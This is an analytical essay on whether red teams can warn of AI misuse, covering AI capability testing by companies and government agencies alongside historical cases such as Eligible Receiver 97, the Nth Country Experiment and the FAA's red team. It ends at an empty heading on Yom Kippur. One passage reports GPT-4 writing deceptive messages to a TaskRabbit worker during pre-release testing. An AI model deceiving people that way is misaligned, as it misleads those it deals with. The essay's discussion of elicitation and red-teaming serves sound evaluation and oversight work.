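# Can dedicated offensive units give early warning of AI misuse?

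## What early warning is, and who tries to give it for AI misuse

Early warning is a judgement that a harmful capability or attack is coming, delivered in time for someone to act on it. The term comes from military intelligence, where analysts tried to warn governments of invasions and missile launches before they happened. In recent years, AI companies and governments have tried to give similar warning of misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or state to cause harm. Much of this work is done by offensive units, also known as red teams, which are standing teams that play the attacker to learn what an attack can achieve.

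The approach is possible because a developer can test an AI model before anyone outside the company can use it. If a team finds that a new model can break into well-defended networks, defenders may have weeks or months to prepare before criminals get a model as capable. Even if these teams forecast misuse well, governments may not do anything differently as a result.

A case from December 2026 illustrates how this works. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. Both groups were testing unreleased models at the time, and both told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography,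 a newer family of methods based on different mathematics. The agency's press release credited disclosures by AI companies (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Defenders need the time because replacing encryption is slow. Operators have to list every place they use the old methods and work out what to do with equipment that nobody can patch. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that US federal bodies have until 2030 to finish and that Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

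Lead time is the interval between a warning and the first real use of the capability it describes. Nobody can calculate it for this case yet, because none of the public statements reports an attacker using the weaknesses. It may already have run out for some data. The NSA believes that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic now to read later, and new encryption does not protect traffic they have already copied.

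### Capability, intent and timing

A warning can be about what a model can do, who intends to misuse it, or when an attack will come. Intelligence analysts have long distinguished capability from intent because each requires different evidence. They can count an army's tanks from the air, but its leaders' plans are hidden and can change quickly.

The encryption warning was about capability. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, which is a guess about intent. No one publicly said when an attack might happen.

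Capability is the only one of these that an offensive unit can examine directly, because it has access to the model. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic described "early warning" signs in its models, whose skill at hacking exercises had risen from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate within a year. It also pointed out that real-world risk depends on equipment, human expertise and physical constraints, which tests of the model leave out. It judged that its models were not yet capable enough to substantially raise risks to national security.

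Warnings also differ in how much notice they give. Strategic warning gives a government months or years of notice that a kind of attack is becoming possible or likely, which leaves time for slow measures such as passing laws, stockpiling vaccines or changing encryption. Tactical warning gives a defender days or less to prepare for a particular attack, for example by disconnecting a network or putting staff on alert. Testing an unreleased model can provide strategic warning, but it can hardly provide tactical warning because it doesn't reveal any real attacker's plans.

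In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company had run the tests over the preceding few days and reached its conclusion the night before publication. The warning came about as fast as one can, but it gave defenders no information about who would attack them.

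Early warning also requires picking out the relevant evidence from everything else. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the field its standard vocabulary for this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). In her usage, a signal is evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy move, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. Wohlstetter argued that American officials in 1941 had plenty of signals of a Japanese attack, including decrypted diplomatic messages. The signals stood out only in hindsight; at the time, much of the same evidence also fitted sabotage or an attack somewhere else. Collecting more material does not solve this problem, because it also brings in more noise.

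The encryption warning was easy to misread. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakened, but did not break, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards the NSA wanted everyone to adopt. On the day of the advisory, Otto presented it as a response to that research. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the new standards were the ones in trouble and delayed moving to them. Three days later, the two companies stated that the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to those papers and did not affect the new standards.

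### From a test to a decision

Six steps must succeed before a dangerous capability in a model leads a defender to do something. Someone must test for the capability, elicit it, judge what the result means, and report it to people who can respond. Those people must then believe the report and act on it. Any of these steps can fail, and later sections examine them. If each step succeeded nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

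Testing can miss problems when testers look in the wrong place. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in the model and neglecting the people and systems around it. A test can also mislead if the model has already seen the answers, so Anthropic wrote new hacking exercises in case the public ones had been in its model's training data.

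Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, and it can completely change the result. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Anthropic's models on realistic practice networks of about 50 machines. The models could not complete an attack on their own. With a purpose-built set of software tools, they followed simple instructions and reproduced something close to a known mass theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. A unit that had stopped after the first attempt would have reported little cause for concern.

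Interpreting results usually takes judgement. In a small study, Anthropic asked novices to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. The model gave some uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with an AI system than with the other tools available. But even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, and the outside experts the company consulted were divided. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps, though another team might have put more weight on the uplift.

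A sound judgement still has to reach the right people. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was holding back because of its hacking abilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps civilian bodies defend their networks, did not have access. Two months later, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) addressed reports that the testing institute had orders to stop publishing its findings.

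A warning is harder to believe when the evidence for it is secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods because publishing them would teach attackers, so nearly everyone has to take the encryption warning on trust. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had received a briefing, that the matter was a big deal and that he could not give all the details. Instead of evidence, outsiders had the word of governments and of large companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, which joined a public call to adopt the new encryption.

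VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause this line of work, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. A security executive Otto interviewed expected critical infrastructure operators to have the most difficulty, since some of them lack the money and staff to move quickly.

### Who does the testing

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines a red team as a team that simulates an adversary's attacks to help defenders protect their systems. Red teams are much older than AI. Majumdar and colleagues trace the name to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The NSA set up red teams in the 1980s to probe the security of classified systems, and the CIA created a unit named Red Cell after the September 2001 attacks.

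In AI, the term covers two different jobs. Some teams attack the model itself, for instance by tricking it into ignoring its instructions. Others use the model to carry out attacks, to find out what a criminal or a hostile state could do with it. Early warning of misuse depends mostly on the second job, but the two overlap because an attacker may first need to get past the model's safeguards.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is the most visible of the company units. Its stated task is to stress-test AI systems, learn the full extent of what they can do and anticipate what comes next. In March 2026 the company moved the team into a new research body under its co-founder Jack Clark (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026), while a job advertisement for the team lists it under Anthropic's Policy organisation. The team routinely works on Claude models before their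 release, but it may have to wait until other developers' models are out. For example, it has examined GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities that, Anthropic noted, was already out without meaningful safeguards.

OpenAI's counterpart has been its Preparedness team, whose head was to develop threat models, run capability tests and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. It told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, the work continues and senior staff divide it by subject. Google DeepMind tests its own models under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy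 that sets levels of dangerous capability in advance.

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. The institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, and Anthropic drew on the results in deciding what level of safeguards the model needed.

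That American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps with elicitation because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and can test in classified settings.

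The NSA began this work most recently. Under an executive order of June 2026, it helps to run classified tests of hacking ability, and its director decides which frontier models, the most capable of their time, qualify for closer government review. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not disclose whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased one. The programme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In December, VandeHei wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, but he named neither the models nor his sources. He also called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, which seems inconsistent with CAISI's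 40 evaluations.

Several AI companies and security firms employ threat-intelligence teams, which track the accounts, malicious software and servers that criminal and state attackers use. This work provides evidence of attackers' intent as well as their capability, while an offensive unit's work provides evidence only of capability. But threat-intelligence teams usually learn of a new kind of attack after someone has tried it, so they can warn later victims but seldom the first one.

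Assessment bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draw on many kinds of evidence, including secret intelligence, to judge how a threat will change and who should respond. After the NSA's advisory, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to change their encryption sooner, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others. Testing a model or spotting an attacker would not have settled which organisations should move sooner.

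There are three main views of what offensive units can add to early warning. Advocates of red-teaming hold that a team that attacks first will find out what attackers can do while defenders still have time to prepare. Some scholars of military intelligence argue that governments often have warning but fail to act on it, so better tests would change little. Advocates of net assessment, a long-range comparison of two sides' strengths, weaknesses and habits, argue that nobody can tell whether a capability is a threat without also studying the defenders and what attackers tend to do.

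## The case for offensive units: find the attack before the attacker does

A developer has access to a model before its release, so its own staff can try to carry out attacks with it before outsiders can. If they succeed, they can show officials a working attack. Advocates of offensive units think this is much harder to dismiss than an argument that an attack might be possible.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument for AI. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper called for developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone obtain weapons, and to use the results when deciding whether to train, release or restrict access to a model. It proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause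 extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it. This rule doesn't depend on intent, which tests of a model can't measure.

Testing can begin before a large model is trained. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers look for early warning signs in smaller models, use them to forecast what the next large model will do, and then test that model at regular intervals during training. The tests should range from easy to hard, so that rising scores show a capability approaching a dangerous level. Forecasts based on smaller models can miss capabilities that appear only in larger ones.

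They also wanted developers to demonstrate worrying capabilities to policymakers, the public and company leaders through videos or interactive demos, with the test results as supporting evidence. They wanted some of the tests to be simple enough for people with little technical knowledge to follow.

Two years later, Anthropic said its red team could work with governments to provide what it called "strategic warning." It also argued, on commercial grounds, that committing in advance to capability thresholds, the levels of tested ability at which it has said it will act, lets it develop models faster because it knows when it has to be careful. The first warnings were for Anthropic itself. When biology tests suggested that its models were approaching a threshold, it invested more in the stricter safeguards it would need, so that they would be ready in time.

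In that example, a company acted on its own tests. The best-known demonstration that changed what a government did is much older than today's AI models.

### Eligible Receiver 97

From 9 to 13 June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the US armed forces, ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. Briefing slides from the Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* describe it as the first large-scale test of how the department would respond to an attack on its information systems.

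The attackers were a red team from the NSA. John Campbell, an Air Force general who led the follow-up, described their mandate at an event recorded in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012). With the deputy secretary of defense's permission, the team spent about six months before the exercise exploring the military's networks, including some classified ones, and breaking in where it could. It had to avoid doing any damage, and it left a marker file in each system as proof of entry.

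The team was not supposed to use inside information or the NSA's special knowledge. According to the slides, every attack used commonly available hacking tools. Because anyone could get these tools, the team's success meant that many people outside the NSA could probably break into the Pentagon too.

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise's scenario from declassified documents. The red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies towards those countries. It simulated attacks on electricity and emergency telephone lines in several American cities, and it actually broke into military computers. The exercise also had a physical side, which stayed secret for two decades. Participants posing as North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the script included attacks on satellite tracking stations in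 which civilians were taken hostage.

The journalist Fred Kaplan later wrote that the team hacked the department's entire network in four days and reached the National Military Command Center on the first, according to SC Media's *Book ‘Dark Territory’ chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems*. The four days do not include the months of reconnaissance. John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense later in 1997, put the team's success rate at a tenth of one percent in an interview for FRONTLINE's *John Hamre* (2003). But he added that this was enough, because an intruder with full control of one machine can basically get into the rest of its network. The team could also have gone further. Its chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said that it had used only about 30% of what it had available.

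Hamre separated what the team had proved from what it had argued. The break-ins were beyond doubt, since messages from the attackers had appeared on the department's computers. He guessed that the team, which was also said to have shown that it could take down the power grid, had "laid out a theoretical argument on how they would do it".

The defenders' biggest problems were organisational. Campbell said the main lesson was that no one was in charge. For the first three days, Hamre said, the players did not believe they were under cyber attack. The slides list an inadequate warning process, little ability to detect attacks and no structure for coordinating the defence of the department's networks. A Marine general who observed the exercise said it was hard to tell a crime from a hostile attack, which made it unclear whether the police or the military should respond.

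### Solar Sunrise and the task force

Less than eight months later, real intruders began breaking into the military's computers. Between 1 and 26 February 1998, they compromised at least 11 unclassified systems through a well-known flaw in an operating system, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified US records. Officials code-named the investigation Solar Sunrise. The United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq at the time, and investigators traced part of the intruders' route to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. Officials feared that the Iraqi government was responsible. The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, guided by an older teenager in Israel.

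The red team had been right about the weakness, but nothing in its work could have identified the attackers. The exercise had portrayed them as hostile states, and when a real intrusion came, officials again suspected a hostile state.

The exercise's lead time is also hard to measure. The exercise took place a little under eight months before Solar Sunrise, but Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, which draws on interviews with former NSA officials, reports that it uncovered foreign spies who were already inside the networks. The warning therefore came too late to prevent espionage. A late warning is a risk whenever a red team uses tools that are already public, and less of a risk when it tests an unreleased AI model.

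The Pentagon did not do enough with the time it had. The slides' summary of Solar Sunrise lists many of the same problems as the exercise, including unresolved legal questions, insufficient intrusion detection and no effective warning system.

On 23 July 1998 the Joint Chiefs decided to set up a Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, according to an official history by its successor, JTF-GNO. The secretary of defense approved it on 4 December, and the Department of Defense's *Joint Task Force on Computer Network Defense Now Operational* (1998) announced that it had started work on 30 December. It was to have a staff of 24. After several reorganisations, it became part of US Cyber Command.

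The armed services were reluctant to give up control of their networks. According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019), the Navy resisted giving the task force automatic authority over units on heightened alert and objected to a draft charter that gave both top jobs to Air Force officers. Campbell, who became the first commander, recalled that planners had to accept a much weaker form of authority than they considered proper.

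Campbell told Jackson (1999), in *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic*, that the task force had grown out of the Eligible Receiver exercise and that Solar Sunrise had reinforced awareness of the problem. In 2012 he called Eligible Receiver the whole reason the task force existed.

The dates suggest that the real intrusions played a larger role than the exercise. The Joint Chiefs made their decision 13 months after the exercise but only five months after investigators caught the teenagers. In testimony he gave while still in office, *Statement of The Honorable John J. Hamre*, Hamre credited the two events jointly with improvements such as a 24-hour watch, intrusion detection on key systems and more red-team exercises. But he described Solar Sunrise in particular as increasing the pressure for a quick response and demonstrating the need for a standing response team.

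The participants also remember the turning point differently. Campbell recalled that Hamre asked a conference room of about 30 people who was in charge and got no ready answer. Campbell and another general who was there both linked this meeting to the aftermath of the exercise. Hamre, speaking to Rhem (2000) in *Computer Security, Y2K Effort Top Hamre Accomplishments*, linked it to the attack in early 1998. They may have been thinking of different meetings, since Campbell said the same question had come up at several.

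Officials most likely learned what was wrong from the exercise and acted on it because of the intrusions. Campbell's staff were already working on the lessons of Eligible Receiver when Solar Sunrise began, so the Pentagon did not have to start diagnosing the problem in the middle of a crisis. Without a real attack, though, the services might have resisted for much longer. Advocates of red teams can fairly claim part of the credit for the task force, but the case doesn't show that a demonstration is enough by itself. The Pentagon was also lucky that the intrusions did so little harm.

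### The Nth Country Experiment

An earlier American project used the same approach for nuclear weapons. By 1964 four countries had tested an atomic bomb, and US officials worried about which would be next. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The experiment tested whether a few capable physicists who were new to the subject could do it using only unclassified material (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

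The National Security Archive (2025) has published the heavily censored record. The laboratory began in spring 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to produce a credible design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information.

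Their supervisors worried that an expert could accidentally steer the physicists towards the answer by looking surprised at a wrong turn or raising an eyebrow at a right one. All communication with the committee that oversaw the experiment therefore had to be in writing. Members of any offensive unit may know more than the attackers they are playing, and this rule dealt with that problem.

The physicists finished their draft report in December 1966, and the experiment ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Nobody built the weapon, so experienced weapon designers judged the design on paper. Dobson and Selden learned the verdict only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran designer there, told them that the weapon would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

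The experiment answered a narrower question than whether a small country could get the bomb. The physicists did not have to obtain the nuclear material, which is still the biggest obstacle, or build and run the factories. They were also unusually able. Asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But the experiment did show that keeping weapon designs secret gave less protection than officials might have hoped.

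Dobson and Selden spent the following months presenting the result to the CIA, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and others in the style of a television news programme. Later versions left out much of the physics. Thirty years later, the organisers of Eligible Receiver also produced a professional-looking news bulletin each day of the exercise, which Campbell remembered as attention-getting. Both teams seem to have understood that officials respond to a presentation they can follow, well before Shevlane and colleagues recommended giving one. But the National Security Archive's account of Dobson and Selden's briefings identifies no policy that changed because of them.

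### Why a positive finding says more than a null one

A red team that carries out an attack proves the attack is possible, but a failed attempt may mean that the attack is impossible or that the team didn't find the way to do it. Livermore had expected its experiment to take a year. If it had stopped then, it would have had no finished design, and officials might have concluded that a small country could not produce one either.

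To see how large the difference can be, suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The red team has an 80% chance of detecting the capability if the model has it, and a 2% chance of reporting it if the model doesn't.

Among 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have the capability. The team would detect it in 240 of them and miss it in 60. Of the 700 models without it, the team would raise a false alarm about 14 and clear 686. Of the 254 positive findings, 240 would be correct, so a positive finding raises the probability that a model has the capability from 30% to about 94% (240/254). Of the 746 null findings, 60 would be wrong, so a null finding lowers that probability to about 8% (60/746).

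An 8% chance may still be too high if the capability could kill thousands of people, and that figure assumes a competent team. If the team detects the capability only 40% of the time, perhaps because of poor elicitation, it misses 180 of the 300 dangerous models, and the probability that a model is dangerous after a null finding is about 21% (180/866). Officials who began at 30% have learned very little from that null finding. A positive finding is still almost as strong evidence as before.

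| Chance of detecting the capability if the model has it | Probability after a positive finding | Probability after a null finding |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 8% |
| 40% | 90% | 21% |

Positive findings are this reliable only because the example assumes few false positives. That assumption is reasonable when anyone can check the result, as with the marker files the NSA team left behind, but less so when a finding depends on opinion, such as expert judgment of whether a written plan would work. If the team wrongly reported the capability in 20% of cases where it was absent, a positive finding would raise the probability only to about 63%, even with the better detection rate.

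No one knows the real detection rate for an AI model either, because no one has a complete list of what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. Anyone who tested it before then would have underestimated it. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might trust test results too much and release dangerous models.

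A second team can help if it uses different methods. If two teams each have a 40% chance of detecting the capability, and their mistakes are independent, two null findings lower the probability that it exists to about 14%. But if both teams use the same methods, they will probably miss the same things, and the second null finding adds little. This is one argument for having government units as well as company ones.

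### Does testing create the danger?

Critics can object that an offensive unit creates the attacks it warns about. To find out whether an attack is possible, someone has to work out how to carry it out, and the method could leak or give others ideas. Shevlane and colleagues took this risk seriously, noting that other people could use a set of test questions to train a more dangerous model, or copy the techniques testers used to draw out a capability.

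Even a result without details can help an attacker by showing that an attack is possible. Shevlane and colleagues repeated an old remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. The Livermore physicists had reached a similar view from experience. They counted knowing that a bomb could be built among their advantages over the much more distinguished scientists who built the first one.

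Part of the reply is that a model usually has the capability whether or not anyone tests for it. A developer that does not test its model will release it anyway, and criminals may be the first to discover what it can do. The flaws that the NSA team exploited in 1997 existed before the exercise, and the foreign spies had apparently already found them.

This reply is weaker when the testers build something new. In the practice-network experiment by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, the models succeeded only with software tools that researchers had made for them. Shevlane and colleagues were more concerned about teams that train a model to be dangerous in order to study it. They compared the most advanced such work to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities. They said this work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

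Tests can also cause harm directly if they reach the outside world. When the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release, the model wrote deceptive messages for the testers to send to a real person on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues recommended safety protocols for such cases. The NSA team's orders to enter systems without damaging them had the same purpose.

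Restricting access deals with much of the risk of leaks. When Anthropic wanted to know what its models could reveal about nuclear weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, did the red-teaming in a classified setting. Livermore gave its physicists security clearances at the start, because anything they designed would be legally secret from the moment they wrote it down. Afterwards, the only facts it treated as unclassified were that the experiment had used open sources and had succeeded.

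A unit can also disclose its findings in stages. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer could tell other developers when a model had passed certain thresholds and hold back further details until release. They were concerned about competition as well as attackers, since a company that learns from test results that it has fallen behind may rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar with the encryption weaknesses in 2026, telling the government first and keeping their methods secret.

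These precautions are reasonable, but they make a demonstration less persuasive because only a few people get to see it. In the late 1990s, after Eligible Receiver alarmed the Pentagon, *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* in Issues in Science and Technology still called the government's evidence of vulnerability to cyber attack "shaky at best". Michael Sare, who led the NSA team, and Abernethy later campaigned to have the exercise declassified. Abernethy had hoped to use it to teach the public about the country's vulnerability, but more than 20 years afterwards the government was still withholding parts of the record.

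## The case that warnings fail because nobody acts on them

The American political scientist Richard Betts is the best-known scholar to argue that governments usually have warning of an attack but fail to act on it. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganisation of the intelligence services could prevent major failures, because most came from the psychology of leaders and few from analysts missing the relevant data. In *Surprise Attack*, he illustrated this with mid-twentieth-century cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He thought political leaders were surprised in these cases because they did not believe the warnings they had.

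If Betts is right, a better offensive unit adds little. Suppose a unit gives correct warning of half the dangers it ought to find, and officials act on one correct warning in five. They then act on 10% of the dangers. A perfect unit would raise this only to 20%, whereas getting officials to act on three in five of the original unit's correct warnings would raise it to 30%. This assumes officials are no more likely to believe a better unit, which Betts's critics dispute.

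Betts also thought that fixing one failure tends to cause another. Before the 1973 war in the Middle East, officials disregarded raw signs of an attack because finished intelligence assessments had played down the danger. A year later, in the Cyprus crisis, American officials made the opposite mistake and relied on the latest raw reports at the expense of careful analysis. Betts saw both benefits and drawbacks in using devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Leaders have little time, and those who aren't experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree.

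Disbelieving warnings can also be a reasonable habit. Betts repeated a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who retired in 1950 after 47 years. The researcher reputedly said that worried colleagues kept predicting war and that he denied it each time, adding, "I was only wrong twice." He had missed both world wars, but if he made one prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time.

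### The FAA's red team

Until late 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated security at American airports. It set up a red team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland, to find out whether security worked under real conditions. The team had four to eight members at any time. They tried to get simulated bombs and weapons onto aircraft at airports in the United States and abroad.

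The airlines were responsible for screening and mostly hired contractors to do it. FAA field offices tested these contractors too, but under standard rules meant to be fair to the airlines. A field tester had to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist would.

One of its team leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, later testified to the commission investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time (Dzakovic, 2003, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*). He said that in 1996 it got all 31 simulated bombs through the baggage system at a major European airport, and that in 1998 it beat the access controls at a large American airport about 85% of the time. When a field office reported that screeners detected 90% of test objects, the red team typically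 found a rate of about 10%.

These figures come from testimony, but official records support at least one of them. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, cited an FAA letter about the European tests, which took place in Frankfurt. Screeners there missed the first 13 test suitcases. The FAA paused the tests so that the airlines could improve, but a few months later screeners missed another 18. The FAA then ended the tests, although it had planned 60.

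Dzakovic also made the more serious charge that managers had deliberately suppressed the results to protect the airlines. The Office of Special Counsel referred his allegations to the transportation secretary, who passed them to the department's inspector general. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) agreed that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but found no evidence of a cover-up.

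Dzakovic told the commission that his manager had ordered him not to write a report after the airport in San Juan, Puerto Rico, failed its tests. The inspector general found a written report for every mission, including this one. In his interview with investigators, Dzakovic had said that he wrote a report but, on his manager's orders, left out an airline manager's remark that the airline was too busy to "do security". His manager denied giving the order, and the colleague who had supposedly heard the remark did not remember it.

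Both sides agreed that some airports had received notice of tests. In August 1999 the team's manager told members to contact local FAA officials before testing the machines that scan baggage for explosives. He said he wanted to avoid wasted trips to machines that were out of order, and did not want team members to give exact dates. Dzakovic said both airports he visited under this rule scored perfectly, and results fell back to normal once he stopped giving notice. The inspector general found slightly higher failure rates after the rule came in. This is weak evidence, though, because many team members seem to have ignored the rule, and Dzakovic said they had also switched to harder test objects.

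The inspector general was much more critical of how the FAA handled the findings. FAA headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems. It sent letters of correction to airlines, but usually gave no copies to the field offices that supervised day-to-day security. The red team's members seldom heard what resulted from their work.

The FAA also faced a legal obstacle. To take action against an airline, it needed evidence from tests whose criteria the screening contractors knew in advance. It considered the red team's findings unsuitable for enforcement because the realistic methods that made the team's tests informative went beyond those criteria. The inspector general did list some fines among the FAA's responses, but saw no lasting improvement in screening.

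The Office of Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and created a substantial danger to public safety. It accepted that nobody had proved deliberate suppression, but thought that neglect had compromised security just as badly. It also criticised the department for not saying which managers were responsible or how it had held them to account.

Frankfurt was a partial exception. Officials already wanted to buy better machines, and they ordered the tests there, expecting poor results, partly to show Congress why it should pay. According to the inspector general, FAA staff afterwards trained screeners with X-ray images of the bags they had missed, and Germany agreed to add layers of security.

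The team had shown that screening was weak, but it did not predict the September 2001 plot. Better baggage screening might not have stopped the hijackers. Dzakovic said a computer system had flagged about half of them, but the rules at the time required only a machine check of flagged passengers' baggage for explosives, and only if a working machine and a trained operator were available. Gomez (2025) notes in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* that the 9/11 Commission criticised the FAA for failing to take aggressive precautions. But the commission also found that people across the government had failed to imagine airliners as weapons.

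The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over screening and promised to track the recommendations from its covert tests. But in 2015, government auditors with no special training got weapons and fake explosives past its checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. Zenko also describes a separate testing programme in which TSA headquarters didn't require local directors to fix the problems found or check whether they had. The agency began reforms and retraining after the auditors' figures leaked to ABC News, so public embarrassment seems to have achieved more than years of confidential audits.

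### Pearl Harbor and the 1932 exercise

At dawn on Sunday 7 February 1932, nearly ten years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, American planes staged a mock raid on the same Hawaiian island. The popular story is only partly right in saying that Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell proved aircraft carriers could surprise the base and that the Navy ignored him.

*Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (U.S. Navy, 1932), the attacking air commander's report, describes 150 planes taking off from two carriers in rough weather about 40 miles from Oahu. Opposition was slight and every plane returned. But their targets were airfields and army depots, not battleships, and several squadrons attacked dummy planes. The carriers had to slow down to launch and recover aircraft, which exposed them to submarines, and an umpire ruled that torpedoes had done 19% damage to one of them.

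The exercise was also a rehearsal for an American attack. In the scenario, US forces were retaking Oahu from an enemy. Shane Reilly, a historian writing in the Army War College's War Room (2026), agrees that the raid exposed gaps in Pearl Harbor's defences and that the umpires played them down by assigning the attackers heavy losses and minimising the damage on shore. But he argues that senior officers learned a lot from it. Admirals concluded that they needed more carriers and more ships to protect them, and the Army's trouble getting troops and guns ashore influenced how it planned landings in the Second World War.

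The Navy had tried a surprise carrier raid before 1932. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, 70 planes surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal in a 1929 exercise, and umpires judged that the planes had destroyed two of its locks. The Navy learned from later exercises how important it was to find the enemy's carriers and strike first, a lesson that War on the Rocks links to American tactics at Midway in 1942.

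American Heritage's *Early Warning* argues that the Navy neglected Yarnell's warning. It portrays him as a prophet whose career suffered because he advocated air power while the Navy kept favouring battleships. It also reports that in 1936 Japan's Navy War College circulated a study recommending a surprise air attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor. American officers had identified the danger at least four years earlier.

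In 1941, American commanders still knew that Pearl Harbor could be attacked from the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that such an attack had been a standard scenario in fleet exercises since 1928. In August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper ran a headline about the danger of an air raid on Oahu, citing General Walter Short, who commanded the Army's forces there. But Washington's "war warning" of 27 November named the Philippines, South-East Asia and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii.

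The Navy learned how to launch a carrier raid but did not prepare adequately to defend against one. Another successful exercise would probably have made little difference, because officers already knew such a raid was possible but had no convincing reason to expect one that week.

### Yom Kippur and the cost of a false alarm

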